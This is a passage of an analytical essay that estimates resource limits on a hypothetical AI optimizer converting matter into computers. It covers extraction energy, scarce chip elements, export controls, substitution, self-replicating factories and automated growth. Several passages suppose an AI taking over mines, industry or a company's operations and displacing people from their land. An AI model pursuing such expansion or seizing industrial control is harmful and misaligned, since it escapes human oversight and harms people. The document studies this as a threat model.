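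This could bring a large improvement for substances already in solution. Seawater contains roughly 0.2 micrograms of copper per kilogram, about 300,000 times less than average crust, but the minimum work to extract it is still only about 0.9 megajoules per kilogram of copper. However, a kilogram of copper is spread through about 5 million tonnes of seawater, and pumping that much water up by one metre takes 49,000 megajoules. Perfect sorting devices would not reduce the pumping energy. To avoid pumping, an optimizer would have to put them where currents bring the water past, and wait for the copper to reach them.

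Solid matter is harder to separate, because an atom inside a crystal can't drift into a pocket. A machine could instead take the crystal apart atom by atom. If it used as much energy per atom as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* assumes for an early assembler (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), it would need about 31 megajoules per kilogram of rock and half a million megajoules per kilogram of copper. That is still about half the energy needed to ionize the rock, because the machine would have to handle every atom to find the few copper atoms.

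Dissolving the rock and letting sorting devices pick out the copper would make more sense. Thermodynamics doesn't require this to take as much energy as Skinner estimated. Rainwater slowly breaks down many silicates without added energy, and the copper can be extracted without splitting silicon from oxygen. Lifting the 17 tonnes of rock that contain a kilogram of copper by 100 metres takes 16 megajoules. Breaking the rock into grains a thousandth of a millimetre wide takes another 37 megajoules, at about one joule per square metre of new surface. If the grinding were perfectly efficient and the machinery recovered all its acid without using energy, copper from ordinary rock might need only about 55 megajoules per kilogram, less than copper from ore needs today.

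Those assumptions are very generous, because real grinders turn nearly all their energy into heat, and recovering acid that has dissolved a silicate takes energy. But the estimate shows that molecular manufacturing might lower Skinner's barrier a great deal if it provided ways to dissolve rock and recover the chemicals with little energy, as well as good sorting devices. The nanofactory designs leave dissolving and recovery to outside suppliers, so they give little evidence about how little energy those steps could take.

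### Is dispersed matter lost for good?

In the 1970s the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that matter, like energy, becomes less available for use over time. Metal wears off coins and rubber off tyres, and the particles scatter until nobody can gather them again. His proposed fourth law of thermodynamics implied that complete recycling is impossible in a system that exchanges energy but not matter with its surroundings. The Earth is nearly such a system, since it receives sunlight but very little material. If he was right, even an AI with unlimited sunlight would gradually lose its usable copper.

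Critics, among them the physicist and economist Robert Ayres, replied that enough energy can recover dispersed matter, and the formula for separation supports this. The minimum work rises by the same small amount with every tenfold dilution, so no degree of dilution makes recovery impossible. Even ionizing average rock takes a finite amount of energy. Physicists have not accepted the proposed fourth law, and the established laws of thermodynamics don't imply it.

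Georgescu-Roegen made a better point about the machinery. Equipment that gathers scattered material wears out and scatters its own material, so supplying energy is not enough. Over its lifetime, the equipment has to recover more of each scarce element than it loses. Drexler's tiny wheels might easily meet this requirement if they were made of carbon, because they would lose no copper as they wore out. A magnetic sorter with copper coils and a one-ampere beam would fall short if it lost more than 0.4 grams of copper a year to wear.

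## Scarce elements as a limit on turning matter into computers

An optimizer that relied on conventional industry would probably try to build a great many computers, since computing power helps with almost any goal. Chip factories need particular elements, and several of these are rare or come mostly from one country. Copper is more abundant than the rarest of these elements, but it sets a tighter limit on the number of computers because each one contains so little of the rarest elements.

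### What computers and robots contain

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) measured the composition of an Nvidia A100, a widely used accelerator (a processor module for AI calculations). It found 32 elements, mostly copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel by mass. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, used these measurements to estimate how much hardware the models' training runs had worn out. The table converts the results to grams per gram of silicon.

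| Element | Grams per gram of silicon |
|---|---|
| Copper | 103 |
| Iron | 3.3 |
| Tin | 1.5 |
| Silicon | 1 |
| Nickel | 0.8 |

Most of the copper is in the heat sink, which draws heat away from the chips. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes nearly all the metal depletion from these cards to the heat sink and circuit board, and most of the carbon emissions to the processor and memory chips, which take a lot of energy to make but contain very little material.

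The rest of a data centre is made of more ordinary materials. *Expert Assessment* (2025) says a standard 15.8-kilogram server contains about 12.3 kilograms of iron and iron alloys and 1 kilogram of copper, though it warns that data on AI data centres are limited. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says robots would need much the same materials as cars, and lists steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. The robots' motors would probably also contain magnets made with neodymium and a little dysprosium, both rare earths.

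Many other elements appear in small amounts. The next table lists the main ones, with 2025 figures from the US Geological Survey's annual review, *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The cobalt and rare earth figures instead come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the rare earth figure is for 2024.

| Material | Use in computers or robots | World output | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
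| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers | 900 t | By-product of aluminium, 99% from China |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, some transistors | No reliable figure | By-product of zinc, also found in some coal |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, linings for chip wiring | 2,500 t | Mines, about half in Congo (Kinshasa) |
| Hafnium | Insulation inside transistors | No figure | Occurs with zirconium |
| Cobalt | Batteries, some chip wiring | 290,000 t | By-product of copper and nickel |
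| Rare earths | Magnets in motors | 390,000 t of oxides | Mostly China |
| Helium | Cooling and inert gas in chip factories | 190 million m³ | Natural gas, a third from Qatar |

Tungsten belongs on the list too, since chipmakers use it to connect transistors to the wiring above them. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) gives a rough composition for the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor: 80 percent silicon, 10 percent copper, 3 percent tin, 2 percent nickel, 1.5 percent tungsten and 0.2 percent gold. These percentages are only indicative because they come from X-ray fluorescence, which detects metals near the surface more easily than deeper ones.

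Making chips requires some materials that don't end up in them, such as helium and high-purity quartz. The quartz has to be pure because manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and any impurity in the crucible can get into the silicon crystal. Much of the best quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina.

### How far a year's hafnium would go

A transistor's gate switches a current on and off through a thin insulating layer, and since 2007 the layer in advanced chips has usually contained hafnium oxide. Suppose the layer were 2 nanometres thick and covered the whole of an A100's processor, which has an area of 8.26 square centimetres. Hafnium oxide weighs 9.7 grams per cubic centimetre and is 85 percent hafnium, so the mass of hafnium would be

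8.26 × (2 × 10⁻⁷) × 9.7 × 0.85 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ grams,

or 14 millionths of a gram.

According to *Zirconium and Hafnium* (Johnston, 2026), nobody has figures for the world's output of hafnium, but the United States imported about 72 tonnes of the unworked metal in 2025. That would be enough for 5 trillion processors at 14 micrograms each. Factories waste much of the hafnium they use, and an accelerator's memory chips may contain more than its processor does. But even if each accelerator took a thousand times as much, American imports alone would supply 5 billion accelerators a year, and the hafnium in each would cost about 5 cents.

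Copper sets a very different limit. Real data centres vary a lot, but suppose each accelerator needs 50 kilograms of copper, counting its share of the server, cables, transformers and cooling equipment. The 23 million tonnes that mines produced in 2025 would be enough for 460 million accelerators if none went to anything else. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight accelerators draws about 12 kilowatts, so 460 million accelerators would need 690 gigawatts, about a fifth of the world's present electricity supply. After five years at that rate, the accelerators would need all the electricity the world now generates, and an optimizer would also need copper for the new power stations and cables.

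### Supply that governments can cut off

In November 2025 the US government published a new list of critical minerals, which are economically important minerals whose supply is easily disrupted. The Center for Land Use Interpretation, an American research organization, counts 60 entries. They include silicon and aluminium, which make up about 28 and 8 percent of the Earth's crust. The 2025 additions included silicon, copper, lead and silver (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*).

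The selection method explains why such common elements qualify. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the USGS modelled 1,200 possible disruptions to trade in 84 minerals and listed a mineral if the probability-weighted loss to the US economy was more than $2 million a year. The results mostly reflect how much the country imports and how few places produce the mineral. Helium isn't on the list, and the United States exports more of it than it imports. Yet *World helium prices spike as Iran conflict disrupts Qatar processing* (Circuit, 2026) reports that helium prices rose sharply in March 2026 after the conflict disrupted gas processing in Qatar. The list is a guide to one country's trade risks and a poor guide to how much of an element exists.

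China's export controls are the best-known example of political limits on supply. In August 2023 China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned all exports of both to the United States. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, reports that China suspended the gallium ban for one year from November 2025.

The controls had a clear effect on germanium. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, reports that China's exports of the metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. The average European price nearly tripled between those years, to $4,100 a kilogram. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds in 2025, but imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55 percent, probably because buyers stocked up before possible changes to tariffs on Canadian goods.

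The United States coped better with gallium. Its imports more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, and the price rose by about 30 percent. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, credits a successful switch to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada. But according to Schnebele's figures, mines and refineries outside China produced only about 9 tonnes of new gallium that year. At least 16 of the 25 tonnes must therefore have come from old stocks, recycled scrap or Chinese gallium that had passed through another country. Although the switch worked, it probably didn't make American buyers independent of China.

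Controls like these could hold back an AI that had to buy its materials, or one whose operators did. They would matter much less to an AI that already ran the mines and refineries, because export licences are a legal rather than physical limit. Human decisions also account for part of the time it takes to open a mine. Antweiler (2024), in *The Future Demand and Supply of Critical Minerals*, puts this time at 10 to 15 years or more for a large mine, including consultation, permits and finance as well as planning and construction. He expects refining capacity to limit the supply of most metals more than the amount in the ground does.

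### Metals that come out with other metals

Several of the elements in the second table have almost no mines of their own. Rhodes (2019), in *Endangered elements, critical raw materials and conflict minerals*, calls them "hitchhikers", because their supply depends on the output of a more common material. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium production, and helium is a by-product of natural gas production. If demand for gallium doubled, producers would not mine twice as much aluminium ore to meet it.

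Producers often recover only a small part of the by-product they could. Schnebele gives the average gallium content of bauxite, the main aluminium ore, as 50 parts per million. The roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year therefore contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, 25 times what refineries recover. Processing would lose some of the unrecovered gallium, but output could still grow many times over without mining more bauxite. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, although none had run out of it.

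Hafnium production could similarly increase. Zircon, the main zirconium mineral, is roughly 1 percent hafnium, and miners extract about a million tonnes of zirconium minerals a year. Most of this goes into ceramics and moulds with the hafnium still in it. Refiners usually separate hafnium from zirconium only when they make zirconium for nuclear reactors, because hafnium absorbs neutrons.

The supply of cobalt and dysprosium depends more heavily on the elements they are mined with. Mines already recover much of the cobalt that comes up with copper and nickel, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that cobalt production can't expand independently of theirs. Rare earths occur together in proportions fixed by geology, and dysprosium is only a small part of the mixture. To get enough for five or ten times as many magnets, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium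 they wanted. A company would struggle to sell the surplus of other rare earths, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that an automated economy could store it or throw it away. For an optimizer, the obstacle would therefore be the work of mining and separating the ore.

Helium is unusual because it escapes into the air after use and, eventually, into space. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, puts identified resources at about 40 billion cubic metres, roughly 200 years' supply at the present rate of use. Large-scale users seldom recycle helium, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. The air contains about 5 parts per million of helium, or around 100,000 years' supply. Collecting it would take much more energy than separating helium from natural gas, but air-separation plants already produce krypton and xenon, which are rarer in air than helium.

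### Copper and the limits of the crust

Elements also differ in how abundant they are in the crust and how concentrated their deposits are. Rhodes notes that several rare earths, despite their name, are about as common in the crust as copper, and that even the rarest stable ones are almost 200 times as common as gold. The rare earths are hard to supply because they seldom form rich deposits and are difficult to separate from one another.

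*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would require if the economy grew and kept using metals in the same proportions. The table gives these estimates as multiples of today's requirement.

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
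| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The estimates leave out better technology, substitutes and sea-floor mining, each of which would lower them. They come from an appendix that the author wrote with a lot of help from AI and describes as less polished than the main text, but the method for copper is simple enough to check. Mines now work ore with about 0.5 percent copper. As the better deposits ran out, the poorest ore worth mining would fall to about 0.37 percent copper for an economy twice the present size, 0.25 percent at five times and 0.15 percent at ten times. Dividing today's grade by each of these grades gives the multipliers, assuming that equipment needs rise in proportion to the rock mined. At 0.15 percent, the ore would be close to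 Skinner's mineralogical barrier, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

The figure for a tenfold economy may be too low for another reason. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so ten times as many buildings, cables and machines would need about 7.2 billion tonnes more. Flanagan reports that, as of 2015, the USGS estimated 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. After subtracting what mines have extracted since, that is enough to bring the stock in use to about seven times its present size. Nodules on the seafloor in one part of the Pacific would add 0.23 billion tonnes, though nobody had mined them commercially by 2025. To go much further, an optimizer would need to extract copper from ordinary rock or build with less copper.

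Antweiler likewise treats copper as an exception, saying that physical scarcity looks unlikely for many metals in the short to medium term. Tantalum is more typical than copper. Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, reports that identified resources should be adequate for projected needs, and known reserves in Australia, Brazil and China alone total 400,000 tonnes, or 160 years of output at the present rate.

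Human bodies contain too little copper to relieve a shortage. An adult has roughly 80 milligrams, so all the people on Earth have some 600 tonnes, about as much as the world's mines produce in 15 minutes.

### Can abundant elements replace scarce ones?

In *The Age of Substitutability* (1976), Harold Goeller and the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that society could run almost entirely on practically inexhaustible materials, with little loss in living standards. Its main materials would be iron, aluminium, magnesium, cement, glass, wood and plastics. They made exceptions for phosphorus, some trace elements used in farming, and fossil hydrocarbons, and they assumed an inexhaustible source of energy. This might be easier for an AI economy than for a human society, because most phosphorus goes into fertilizer, which computers don't need.

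Thomas Graedel and colleagues reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *On the Materials Basis of Modern Society* (2015). They looked for the best available substitute for each major use of 62 metals and similar elements. For a dozen of them, substitutes for the major uses were inadequate or didn't seem to exist. None of the 62 had excellent substitutes for all its major uses.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of substitution. Graedel's team asked what could replace an element in products of roughly their present design. Goeller and Weinberg asked whether people could meet the same needs in some other way, given time to rebuild. For example, dysprosium helps neodymium magnets work at high temperatures, and ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. But a motor doesn't need a permanent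 magnet. Antweiler notes that induction motors use copper and aluminium instead of rare earths. An optimizer would only need the wheel to turn, so Goeller and Weinberg's question is closer to the one it would face.

Even so, a redesign usually has drawbacks, and some substitutes are scarce themselves. Tolcin lists gallium arsenide as a replacement for germanium in certain electronics, and Friedline lists iridium and rhenium among the replacements for tantalum at high temperatures. Aluminium or ceramic capacitors can replace tantalum ones, with some loss of performance or at a higher cost. According to Goodin, nothing can replace helium for cooling below about −256 °C.

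Copper has good substitutes in most of the uses that matter for computers. Aluminium conducts electricity 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section and is about a third as dense. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. Aluminium conducts heat about 60 percent as well as copper, so it also works in heat sinks if they are larger. Optical fibre, which is mostly silica, can replace copper wire for carrying data.

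This change alone would greatly increase the number of accelerators an optimizer could make from ordinary rock. A tonne of average crust contains 60 grams of copper and about 82 kilograms of aluminium. Since aluminium does the same job at half the weight, the tonne could supply heat sinks and conductors for about 2,700 times as many accelerators with aluminium as with copper. With today's production methods, however, the aluminium version of a cable takes about 1.5 times as much energy to make as the copper one.

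Replacing the scarce elements inside the chip would be harder, but computers can be made almost entirely of abundant elements. Engineers once made processors mainly from silicon, silicon oxide and aluminium wiring, with traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus to control how the silicon conducts. They introduced copper wiring in the late 1990s and hafnium a decade later, when the silicon oxide layer had become so thin that current leaked through it.

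Old products give a rough idea of how much performance chips would lose without scarce elements. Nvidia's best graphics card of 2006, which had no hafnium in its transistors, did about 2 billion calculations a second per watt. The A100, launched in 2020, does about 49 billion of the same kind, more than 20 times as many. Much of that gain came from better circuit designs and finer manufacturing, which an optimizer would keep as far as it could, so the loss from giving up hafnium alone should be less than 20-fold. It might be very small, because memory makers already use oxides of zirconium, the element chemically most similar to hafnium. But the 2006 card also had copper wiring, and a chip without copper or tungsten would do worse.

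An optimizer would have little reason to accept such losses while it could still get the trace elements, and the hafnium example suggests it could get them for a very long time. Its most practical computer would probably use aluminium for the heavy parts and scarce elements only for the thin layers where a few milligrams make a large difference.

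## Self-reproducing factories built from ordinary machines

An optimizer trying to build many computers would also need more mines, refineries and chip plants, and could get them fastest by having factories build more factories. Von Neumann showed that a machine can copy itself if its surroundings supply the parts. Engineers have since tried to design sets of ordinary machines that could copy themselves starting from soil and sunlight. Nobody has built such a set, but the designs give some idea of how far conventional industry could go in using common matter.

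### Closure and its kinds

A self-reproducing system has full closure if it can supply everything a copy of itself needs. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, divides closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure means the system can extract all its materials and make and assemble all its parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure means it can control the work without outside help. A factory whose robots need an operator on Earth could have matter and energy closure, but it would lack information closure.

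Closing the list of parts is harder than it sounds, because the machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains P kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r further kinds that are not yet on the list. The full list then has

P (1 + r + r² + …) = P / (1 − r)

kinds, provided that r is less than 1. With 1,000 kinds and an r of 0.9, the list stops at 10,000. If r is 1 or more, it never stops.

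A factory can have high closure by mass even if it has to import many of its parts. A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure needs only 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. Space engineers call these imports vitamin parts, and they include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The table shows the imports needed as the number of factories doubles.

| Doublings | Factories | Imports for the latest doubling | Total imports |
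|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 t | 4 t |
| 5 | 32 | 64 t | 124 t |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 t | 4,092 t |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 million t | 4.2 million t |

Ten doublings produce more than 100,000 tonnes of factories with only 4,092 tonnes of imports. But the need for imports doubles as fast as the factories do. If suppliers can deliver only 100 tonnes a year and each doubling takes a year, they can't supply the 128 tonnes needed for the sixth doubling. From then on the system can add at most 25 factories a year, however much ore and sunlight it has.

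### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it estimated that 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, but that machinery able to copy itself would need less than 20. Four members of the 1980 summer study broke away from their team to design a self-reproducing factory, with the encouragement of NASA's head, Robert Frosch.

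The study's factory would start as a 100-tonne seed. Robots would melt lunar soil into a paved platform 120 metres across, then dig up more soil around the edge and feed it to a chemical plant. Other machines would cast the metals into parts and trim them with lasers, and assembly robots would put the parts together under a canopy of solar cells. The seed would copy itself in one working year, using about 1.7 megawatts. A working year takes two calendar years in the study's tables, presumably because the factory stops during the two-week lunar night. After ten working years there would be 512 factories, or about 12,000 if all the machines worked together on each new copy in turn.

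The team started by assuming the 100 tonnes and the one year. Its estimates for the subsystems then added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, needing between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

The study is more useful on why the last few percent of closure are the hardest. For each element, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process per kilogram of product:

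R = p / (e × s),

where p is the element's share of the product, s its share of the soil and e the fraction that the plant recovers, which the study took to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, so a product that is 10 percent aluminium has an R of 1.6 for that element. The soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a product that is just 1 percent copper has an R of about 750. If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the most demanding element sets the total. The table gives the study's results for full closure.

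| What the factory makes | Elements | Soil per kg of product |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials that US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A simpler average of US consumption | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar seed | 18 | 45 kg |

All three reach 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The remaining 10 percent takes ten to a thousand times as much soil. A lunar factory that used every element modern industry uses would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would spend nearly all its effort sifting soil for trace elements.

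The team therefore designed the lunar plant to work without the scarce elements. The 18 elements it uses include iron, aluminium, silicon and titanium, but not copper. Leaving elements out often meant accepting a worse process. For example, chemical companies usually make nitric acid with a platinum catalyst, but the lunar plant would pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, which converts at most 2.5 percent of the gas.

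Accounts differ on what the factory would still need from Earth. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) says the 100-tonne seed would reach only 80 percent closure, with the rest of each copy coming from Earth. In their own text, Freitas and Gilbreath aim for full closure of materials, parts and energy, and outline how to make each chemical from the others. The seed should therefore be the only shipment. But they never listed the factory's parts individually, and they could not specify how to extract boron without knowing more about where it occurs on the Moon. NASA's next leadership did not fund the project.

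### A colony that runs on dirt and sunlight

The physicists Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin came closest to describing a way to use ordinary matter without nanotechnology. In 1992, while discussing how to turn carbon dioxide from the air into rock, they concluded that nobody could afford the machinery unless it built itself. In a 1995 paper they proposed a colony of solar panels and small robots that would spread across a desert, using only dirt, air and sunlight.

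Lackner and Wendt called their proposed robots auxons, from the Greek word for growing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes machines 10 to 30 centimetres in size, about one to every 10 square metres, running on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks. Some would dig up an inch of dirt and others would carry it to ovens. The rest would shape the metals, make panels and assemble parts. The colony would have no central computer. Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that Lackner wanted cheap, simple machines that respond to what is next to them, so that the colony could keep working if it lost one.

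The chemistry has to cope with the fact that most metals in dirt are bound to oxygen. Aluminium smelters dissolve the oxide in cryolite, a fluorine compound that lets it melt at a much lower temperature, but fluorine is scarce in dirt. Lackner and Wendt planned to remove the oxygen with silicon, carbon and hydrogen alone, and accepted temperatures of up to 2,300 °C as the price. For iron, the cycle balances like this:

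2FeO + Si → 2Fe + SiO₂

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

2CO + 2H₂ → 2C + 2H₂O

2H₂O → 2H₂ + O₂

The last step uses electricity. These steps recover the silicon, carbon and hydrogen, so their only net effect is to split iron oxide into iron and oxygen. The full cycle has ten steps and separates the ten most common elements in desert topsoil. Bass writes that silicon removes oxygen from sodium, potassium and magnesium, as it does from iron, while aluminium needs carbon and the highest temperatures. Parts of the cycle have been tried in industry. Reynolds Metals built a pilot plant that made aluminium with carbon, which worked but cost too much.

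The physicist Theodore Taylor had imagined a "Santa Claus machine" that would separate every element in its raw material. A rough calculation shows why Lackner and Wendt's restriction to common elements makes their plan far more practical. An inch of dry soil weighs about 38 kilograms per square metre. If it is 5 percent iron and otherwise resembles average crust, it holds 1.9 kilograms of iron and 3.1 of aluminium, but only about 2 grams of copper. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts an auxon at about 20 kilograms, or 2 kilograms per square metre of colony. The top inch of the colony's own land could supply that much iron and aluminium. If the colony needed a kilogram of copper per square metre, it would have to dig down about 11 metres.

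Energy is a tighter constraint. Estimates of the doubling time range from three to six months. In 4.6 months, a square metre of desert solar panel at 20 percent efficiency produces about 530 megajoules, which must be enough to build another square metre of colony. Making two kilograms of aluminium for the robots would take at least 58 megajoules, and about 420 with present industrial methods. The remaining energy would have to make the new panel, tracks and ovens. Doubling that fast is therefore possible in theory, but only if the colony used mostly steel and fused dirt or had much more energy-efficient smelters than today's.

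Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. To do that, it would have to double every 3.7 months, but Bass gives a doubling time of six months. At that rate, the colony would cover about 5,600 square kilometres after ten years and would take 16 years to cover North America. Growth would also slow as the colony spread, because machines in the middle have no free land beside them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that growth on a surface soon becomes quadratic, with the number of machines rising as the square of the time. Freitas and Gilbreath answer that machines in the interior can keep contributing if the system carries their output to the edge. This works for a small colony, but the edge of a round colony would have to move outward by about 800 kilometres in six months during the last doubling before it covered North America.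 Many separate colonies would sustain this growth better than a single one.

The larger gap is in closure. Lackner and Wendt showed that their process chemicals could come from the ten elements, but they did not work out what the auxons, crucibles, temperature sensors or chip plant would be made of. They also admitted that hydrogen was very likely to leak at 1,800 °C, which is dangerous in air. The ovens also need a lining. Aluminium oxide melts at about 2,070 °C and magnesium oxide at about 2,850 °C, but hot carbon attacks magnesium oxide well below its melting point. NASA's team had preferred to dissolve its soil in hydrofluoric acid, at much lower temperatures, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that such methods leave fewer impurities, which would matter for solar cells and even more for chips.

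*The 2 Ingredients for Self-Replicating Solar Power* (Welsh, 2010) describes a later, much less ambitious plan, the Sahara Solar Breeder. Its factories would refine desert sand into silicon for solar panels, and the panels would power more factories.

If the auxon colony worked, it would add common dirt to the materials ordinary industry can use, though it would not make all matter interchangeable (grade 2). The threat to people would be losing their land. Freitas and Gilbreath retell an idea of the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose rock-eating machines inspired Lackner and Wendt. In it, a company sells a seed that grows into a country's basic industries, but guarantees it only if the buyer keeps people out of the area until it finishes growing.

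### Later plans for the Moon

Later designers have mostly tried to start with less. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes sending machines that cannot copy themselves but can make cruder machines, comparable to those of the 1700s. Each generation then builds a better one. The second and third generations still import electronics from Earth, the fourth builds machines for making chips, and the fifth makes the chips. In the paper's model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. If manufacturing is faster and 41 tonnes are landed, the total can reach 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots.

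The wide gap between those results suggests that the inputs are very uncertain. Metzger and colleagues call their estimate very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth in the early years. Their plan also relies on robots becoming steadily more independent, until they can build a chip plant as easily as people do.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has focused on building the machine itself from lunar materials. He argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that 3D printing could lead to universal construction. The printer would also have to make its own motors, and his *Biological machine from engineering materials* (2020) presents work on printing electric motors from basic materials as the key step. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar industry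 that recycles all its reagents and runs on nuclear fission. Closure favours simple designs and common minerals in this plan too, but full closure still requires some material from asteroids.

### What people have built

The NASA team suggested developing a self-reproducing factory in three stages. Robots would first assemble copies of themselves from large prepared units, then do so from small components such as chips and gears, and finally build the machines that make the components. Laboratory robots have roughly reached the first stage. Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian built a LEGO robot that assembles a copy of itself, and in 2005 a team at Cornell University showed a stack of four motorized cubes that built another stack in a few minutes. But people supplied the units for both robots ready-made. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* comments that the LEGO robot copies itself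 unusually fast for its size, and the prepared parts are an obvious reason.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, first copied its plastic parts in 2008. Early versions printed roughly half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, but a person had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, then assemble the machine. Unlike RepRap, the laboratory robots assemble parts, but they do not make them, and neither system starts from raw material.

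### The chip factory

Chips are the hardest parts for a self-reproducing factory to make. Zyvex, the company whose assembler design appeared earlier, observed in the late 1990s that a semiconductor plant cannot manufacture itself, and blamed this for the rising cost of each new generation of plants. Zyvex was promoting an alternative, but the observation is fair, since a chip plant makes no lenses, pumps or robot arms. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips now weigh about 180 tonnes each, nearly twice as much as the lunar seed.

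*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the NASA team allowed only 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts for its chip plant. A factory can use much simpler chips than the best ones, but then it needs more of them. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits. In 1980 a good memory chip held 65,536 bits, so each copy would have needed about 4 million such chips to store the description. Magnetic tape could have held much of it, but the factory would have had to make the tape.

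Today those 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, fit on a memory card that weighs less than a gram. Chips are the hardest part to make, but they are so light that they are also the easiest to import. If each 100-tonne factory needed a kilogram of advanced chips, ten doublings would use about a tonne of chips. Twenty doublings would produce about 100 million tonnes of factories and use about 1,050 tonnes of chips. Metzger and colleagues expect even tiny chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades, but an optimizer on Earth would have no launch costs. Its factories could double many times using chips from existing plants, as long as those plants and their suppliers kept working.

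### The one system that already copies itself

No machine large enough to see has yet reproduced itself from raw material. Sceptics can reasonably count this against the idea, since people have been designing such machines for more than forty years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an economic explanation. A machine shop might take months to a year to reproduce itself, so growing a seed factory a millionfold would take 2 to 20 years, and by then the factory might be obsolete. Few investors would wait that long when they can buy machines from existing manufacturers. This explains the lack of commercial interest, but it does not show that the machines would have worked.

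A stronger reply is that industry as a whole already reproduces itself. Together, the world's machines make every kind of machine from ore, oil, sand and air. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism of people and machines. This shows that a very large system can achieve matter closure, but not how small such a system could be, and they say that nobody knows the minimum size. An AI that controlled existing industry would not need to know it.

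People still supply much of the information and labour that factories need. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the Japanese company Fanuc planned a plant where robots would make robots, with output worth $70 million in the first year and only 100 supervisory staff. The plan greatly reduced labour, but it still needed those staff and did not cover the mines and steelworks that supplied the plant. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a LessWrong post, describes a company that had tried for more than a decade to automate its production fully. Its machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, though some needed frequent attention. An AI that took over such a company would already have the machines, parts and materials, but it would still need another way to do the work that people did between those runs.

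## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

If an AI could do the work that people now do in mines and factories, it wouldn't need a specially designed seed factory, because industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. Industry's growth rate would then depend on how much its equipment produces and how much of that output goes into making more equipment. Governments collect most of the necessary figures, and in the 1930s von Neumann worked out how to calculate a maximum growth rate from such figures.

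### Von Neumann's growth rate

The figures come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the same decade. A table lists what each industry buys from the others to make its products, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

A hypothetical economy with two industries and one kind of machine shows how the calculation works. Each machine can either make 4 tonnes of steel a year in the steelworks or build one new machine a year from 2 tonnes of steel in the machine shop. One machine in ten wears out each year. Suppose the steelworks has 50 machines and the machine shop has 100.

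- The steelworks makes 200 tonnes of steel a year.
- The shop turns all of it into 100 new machines.
- Fifteen machines wear out, so the economy gains 85.

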